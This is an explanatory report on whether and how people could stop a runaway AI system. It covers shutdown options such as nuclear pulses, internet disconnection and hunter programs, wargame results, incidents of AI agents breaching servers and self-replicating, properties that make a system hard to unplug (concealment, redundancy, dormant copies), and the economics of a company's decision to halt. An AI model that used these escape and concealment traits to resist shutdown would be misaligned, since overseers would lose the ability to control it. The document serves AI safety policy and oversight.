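The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which might destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth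 of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake this for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but might be no more effective. One approach is to disable the 13 root servers behind the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day if all 13 went down, but an AI might not need website names. Another approach is to make the largest networks stop directing traffic, which would require control of many companies outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, including planned ones. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange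 points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to hunt for the copies without the internet.

The third option is to release other programs against the AI. Some would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete its copies. These programs could run on entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a program independent enough to defeat the AI might also escape human control, and restrictions to prevent that might make it lose.

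Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. The hunter programs look somewhat more promising than the others but are highly speculative. If officials know where the AI is running, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. The study leaves out measures that need other countries' help, so it doesn't show that a coordinated shutdown would fail. Governments that had agreed on one beforehand could each shut down the machines in their own territory.

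### An attack with no known culprit

Other countries' help may depend on whom officials blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which RAND tested this. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a huge cyberattack by an unknown culprit had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems around the world. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

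Players who suspected China of the attack wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response needed in the second.

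Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations, so the exercises are better evidence of how hard the choice is than of what a real government would do. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world by the time players had to respond.

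A week of uncertainty is realistic, though. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. Smith and colleagues report that the players found some measures worth taking whoever was to blame, including isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolation would help most in the first days, before anyone knew the culprit, but officials would still need to know which data centres to isolate.

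### Could people just unplug it?

The events of 2026 give some support to the view that people could halt a runaway AI. The agents that broke into another company's servers in July depended on a model that stayed on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could stop it once it knew about the break-in. The agent that reached the internet in September also stopped when staff ended its training run. By early December, there appeared to be no documented case of an AI system sustaining itself at scale outside data centres that its developer or a customer controlled, although a small case could easily go unnoticed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a model copied itself across rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, but the researchers had deliberately made the machines easy to break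 into. It would be much harder for a model to survive for months while people were looking for it.

A system that hasn't escaped can also become hard to unplug. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that could each be enough to make it so: speed, concealment, redundancy, other people's dependence on the system, an ability to defend itself, and replication. Developers already build in redundancy to make their services reliable, and a successful product creates dependence whether or not anyone intends it.

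Some argue for preparing before the first escape because the most useful preparations are hard to make afterwards. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking AI chips internationally soon, because delay makes this harder. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies that restart when a shutdown ends, so officials would have to keep the restrictions in place until they had removed the threat. That could take far longer than the shutdown itself, and hospitals, food suppliers and power companies would need plans for coping in the meantime.

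For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that pause trading on a stock exchange. They could reset quickly, and companies and regulators could begin building them now with fairly little political difficulty. For an AI that resists, he proposes a planned series of increasingly severe measures, which would need authorisation at the level of national security.

Both sides could be right, because one is describing today's systems and the other is worried about how long preparation takes. Suppose a closed model became able to survive on its own outside a data centre. If open models caught up in that ability as fast as they do on general tests and hacking, anyone could download a model with the same ability three to seven months later. The chip-tracking proposal now before Congress might not take effect until December 2027, so a government that waited for the first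 escape before acting would probably be too late to use chip tracking. Agreements with data-centre operators to isolate suspect machines on request would take much less time to arrange.

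## Why might those who can stop a system choose not to?

Nothing halted the AI system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez examined. Often no one had the legal authority or the technology to stop it, and carelessness may explain some other cases. But a company can also deliberately leave a dangerous system on, because a halt costs it money immediately and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

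### The cost of a halt against the cost of a disaster

Let p be the probability of a disaster if the system keeps running, L the firm's own loss if the disaster happens, and C the cost of halting. If a halt would certainly prevent the disaster, a firm that considers only its own money should halt when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/L.

In an invented example, halting costs $1 billion, and a disaster would cost the firm $20 billion in damages and lost business and cost everyone, including the firm, a total of $200 billion. The firm halts if the probability of disaster is above 5%, while the public would want it to halt above 0.5%. At a probability of 2%, carrying on costs the firm $600 million less on average than halting, but exposes everyone together to an average loss of $4 billion.

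Now suppose some customers would leave for rivals during the halt, raising the firm's cost to $3 billion and its threshold to 15%. The public's threshold stays the same because the rivals gain the $2 billion the firm loses.

| Invented case | Cost of halting to the firm | Firm halts above | Cost of halting to everyone | Public wants a halt above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customers leave | $1 billion | 5% | $1 billion | 0.5% |
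| Some customers leave for rivals | $3 billion | 15% | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Customers stay, but lose $3 billion of their own work | $1 billion | 5% | $4 billion | 2% |

The last row shows that a firm could be too quick to halt, although the usual complaint is that firms are too slow. Customers' losses from a halt count for the public but not for the firm, unless it has to compensate them. If those losses exceeded $9 billion, the firm would be more willing to halt than the public would like.

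A disaster costing $200 billion is within the range some developers expect. In September, Anthropic's chief executive worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within six to twelve months a more capable version of July's swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What a day offline would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was reportedly $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The third-quarter figure is about $183 million a day. If Anthropic withdrew all its models, it would lose $1 billion of revenue in five and a half days and $3 billion in a little over two weeks. It would probably save little, since it would still owe most of the rent on its computers.

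Anthropic could afford a short halt. Mowshowitz estimates that it has $131 billion on hand, so a week without revenue would use up about 1% of that. A halt of many months would be harder to afford, because the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

The company's owners might worry more about the share price than about lost sales. The press reported before the company's planned listing that it wanted a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. When the third-quarter figures showed slower growth, prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in its value. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $60 billion, or almost eleven months of revenue. A halt that made investors doubt the company's future could therefore cost far more than the lost sales.

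But a high valuation also gives the owners more to lose in a disaster. If a disaster wiped out a tenth of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, the loss would be $150 billion, so a halt that cost $1 billion and prevented the disaster would be worth it if the chance of disaster were above 0.7%. Whether investors push a company towards halting or away from it depends on whether they think halting or continuing is more likely to ruin it.

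A few customers have a lot of influence over Anthropic. Five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. At the third-quarter rate, that share would be about $46 million a day. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. A customer that buys Claude there can try another company's model without finding a new supplier.

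Even stopping individual abusers costs a company revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. For the first half of the year alone, that share would be between $800 million and $1.1 billion.

### How quickly customers can leave

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* explains that the order followed Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk for refusing. The government chose the six-month limit, so it doesn't measure how long the change took. Still, the government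 wanted to drop Anthropic and thought its own military might need half a year to do so.

A short halt costs the developer less when customers take a long time to switch providers, but it is harder on those customers. A customer that needs six months to move will probably still be there after a week's outage, but it will have gone that week without the service. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue even though Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June. This is weak evidence about a complete halt, since Anthropic's other models stayed online and demand was already growing quickly.

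An outage outside AI shows how unevenly the costs of a shutdown can fall. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription business in the following months. Its customers had suffered badly, but replacing security software on every computer would also have been disruptive. They might have been less forgiving if CrowdStrike had shut down their computers deliberately.

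Customers can also make a company reverse a decision to withdraw a system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a model they were attached to. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, even though essential services such as hospitals did not depend on it and its replacement was already available.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises businesses to plan for a shutdown, which can reduce their own losses. A customer with a tested backup has less reason to object to a halt, but it also has less reason to come back afterwards, and that may make the developer more reluctant to halt the system.

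### Ambiguous warnings and repeated delays

The example so far assumes that the firm knows the probability of a disaster. In practice, it gets an alert that may be a false alarm. Suppose that one job in 10,000 would cause the disaster, and that a monitor flags 95% of those jobs and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million jobs, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so a flagged job has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. With the invented figures, that chance is high enough for the public to want a halt that costs $1 billion, but far too low for the firm to want one.

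The answer changes if the firm can pause only the flagged job. If that pause costs $10,000, a one-in-two-million chance of a $20 billion loss would justify it. The 10,000 false alarms would then cost about $100 million in total, which is expensive but not unreasonable compared with the potential loss. A precise control is worth having even where a blunt one exists, because people are more likely to use it.

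False alarms cost money and also do harm. Perez points out that a stop button can fail because nobody presses it when they should or because somebody presses it without good reason. Even on an escalator, a sudden stop can injure riders.

Waiting for better evidence is often sensible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, in which case each hour the system keeps running causes $1 billion of the $20 billion loss. Waiting an hour then costs the firm $100 million on average. If the firm will know by the end of that hour whether the alarm is real, it should wait, because there is a 90% chance that it will avoid a needless $1 billion halt. But if the evidence is no clearer after an hour, the argument for waiting another hour is just as tempting. After ten such hours, the average cost of waiting equals the cost of the halt.

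Second Thoughts gives several examples of this from outside AI. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite explicit warnings about the cold, and all seven people aboard died. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor put off a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived, and more than 70,000 people did not get out. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad while a storm grew into a hurricane, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. The rocket survived and flew six days later, which may make it easier to take a similar risk next time.

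The people who decide whether to stop a system can be blamed for the losses a shutdown causes, even when it prevents a disaster. If NASA had postponed the Challenger launch, the delay would have been expensive, and there would have been no explosion to prove the engineers right. A manager who shuts down an AI system in time may likewise anger customers without being able to show that the shutdown was necessary. Shareholders and staff would know what they had lost, but the people it protected would not know they had been in danger.

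People who lose out from a decision can put heavy pressure on those who made it, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. It fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Senior staff had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his removal put the deal in doubt. One reader of the Second Thoughts essay objected that the board failed because it gave no convincing reason, and that a shutdown backed by good evidence would hold. That is probably right about many cases, but the evidence in an AI emergency may be confidential or hard for outsiders to follow.

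Money already spent can also make people reluctant to halt a system. A developer does not recover the cost of months of training by leaving a model running, so that cost should not affect the decision. Neither should rent it owes whether or not it halts. Yet an executive who approved the spending may find it hard to write off. OpenAI did write off such spending in September, when it abandoned training the model that had reached the internet.

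Government officials may hesitate to order a long halt of the leading models because it could make share prices fall, which would hurt millions of voters. About 40% of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth is in the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### When competition stops a halt

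In the prisoner's dilemma that headline refers to, two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Axios applies it to developers that would like to slow down together but would lose too much by slowing down alone. It can also apply to halting a system, but only when the danger falls within a certain range.

Suppose two firms find the same flaw in their running systems, and each system has a 10% chance of causing a separate disaster. The other invented figures stay the same. The table shows the average cost to one of the firms.

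| | The rival halts | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The firm halts | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| The firm carries on | Nothing, because $2 billion of new business offsets a $2 billion expected loss | $2 billion |

Carrying on is cheaper for the firm in both columns. The rival faces the same choice, so both carry on at a cost of $2 billion each, even though halting together would have cost them $1 billion each. This happens at any probability between 5% and 15%. Below 5%, neither firm would gain even if both halted, and above 15%, each would halt regardless of what the other did.

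An agreement between the two firms would therefore lower each one's threshold from 15% to 5%. It would not narrow the gap between 5% and the public's 0.5%, because that gap comes from harm to outsiders.

The events of 2026 show that a company can stop alone despite competition, which some people in the industry claim is impossible. OpenAI paused research systems and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind July's intrusion (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman put off listing the company's shares, saying it had too much safety work to do.

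The pauses did not obviously weaken OpenAI's position either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an enthusiastic reception for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic, which had resisted a general pause, struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. However, he attributes this to things like unpopular models and restrictions on how Fable handles data, and a single quarter is weak evidence.

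Rivals may also slow down without a deal. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admits that the comparison is slightly generous to the developers, because racing drivers have a rule to follow and the developers had no formal agreement.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that competition makes some halts much more expensive. OpenAI mostly stopped systems that it had not yet sold to anyone. According to TechRadar, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up a Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had turned down over its terms, even as nearly a thousand of their employees urged them not to weaken their limits on military use. A developer that withdrew a popular product for months could expect rivals to go after its customers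 too.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that caution can be a competitive advantage. He expects accidents to be a normal part of using AI, so the winner will be whoever keeps the most benefit after losses from accidents. A company that starts later but has fewer accidents could therefore overtake the leader. This argument is persuasive when a company suffers from its own accidents, as a hospital would if it deployed a reckless agent and lost its records. It is weaker when an agent attacks strangers, because the victims bear the harm and the developer may never compensate them.

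### Attempts to make stopping less costly

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by employees of the leading AI developers, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement, published on 28 July, warns that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing progress. By mid-September it had 1,293 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

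The statement does not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a neutral party to verify that everyone was complying, but did not want a pause itself.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, with a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
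2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk endorsed the essay within an hour, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know it was a bid to capture the regulators.

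Others also doubted the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company led the race and prepared to sell shares. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the developers' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the developers, objected to restraint itself and advised them to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

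The first step has made the most progress. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The White House accord recommended similar measures to other developers. Amodei also credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The second step has gone more slowly. His November essay gives an early outline of a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems can take over the work of improving themselves.

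Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that everything beyond the evaluators has to apply across the industry, and that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. Amodei still calls a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

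The pacing proposals concern development, and a developer could keep to every limit on its pace while leaving a runaway system on. Perez likewise objects that they do not settle who may stop a system already in operation, or on what evidence. They could still help indirectly, because an evaluator inside each company might discover a dangerous deployment sooner and could confirm to one developer that its rivals had switched off systems with the same flaw.

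An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, comes closer to what a joint halt would need. Under it, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work. Other developers learn of the result, pause related work too, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. A version for running systems could apply when two companies' products share a dangerous flaw. It would not help when only one company's system is at fault, as in July, because the rivals would have nothing to switch off. They could agree not to recruit the affected company's customers during the halt, but competition law is meant to prevent agreements not to compete.

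Liability would give firms a reason to weigh the harm to outsiders. If courts made the firm in the invented example pay for half of the $200 billion, its own loss would be $100 billion, and it would halt when the risk exceeded 1% instead of 5%. But a firm cannot pay more than it has, and victims must be able to prove which company's agent attacked them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new safety laws should leave existing liability in place and that liability alone will not keep AI safe.

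### A weaker model in reserve

A developer can make a halt less disruptive by giving customers something else to use. Suppose a developer receives credible reports that copies of its best model are working together on a cyberattack. Some customers use the same model to defend their networks. The developer warns them, routes their requests to an older model that it trusts more, and adjusts the instructions to suit that model. The customers put extra people on watch until the better model returns. Everyone involved has rehearsed these steps.

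Developers already partially restrict access to their models on a small scale. According to Perez, Fable 5 launched with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The user still got an answer, and Anthropic did not have to choose between full access and none.

In the invented example, suppose the weaker model preserves 80% of the revenue the firm would otherwise lose directly, and half of the customers who would have left stay. The cost of halting then falls from $3 billion to $1.2 billion, and the firm's threshold falls from 15% to 6%.

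That assumes the weaker model is safe. A developer often trains its models in similar ways and on similar tasks, so two of them may have the same fault. If there is a 30% chance that the replacement would cause the same disaster, switching removes only 70% of the risk, and the firm's threshold goes back up to about 9%. A much older model is less likely to share the fault, but it is less likely to be capable of the work and may be easier for an attacker to trick.

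The replacement also needs computers. A smaller model usually needs fewer chips for each request, but the developer must have it ready to load and know that it can handle all the users switching to it at once. Customers who plan to switch to a rival face the same problem, because rivals might not have enough spare capacity to serve them all if a leading developer halted all its models.

The most serious danger is that the fallback would also keep the faulty agent running. As with a rollback, the travel company's agent would go on refunding trips that nobody had cancelled. To prevent this, the developer would have to cut off the suspect account completely while moving everyone else to the older model. If it cannot tell which accounts are suspect, it must either leave the agent with a working model or cut off the hospitals too.
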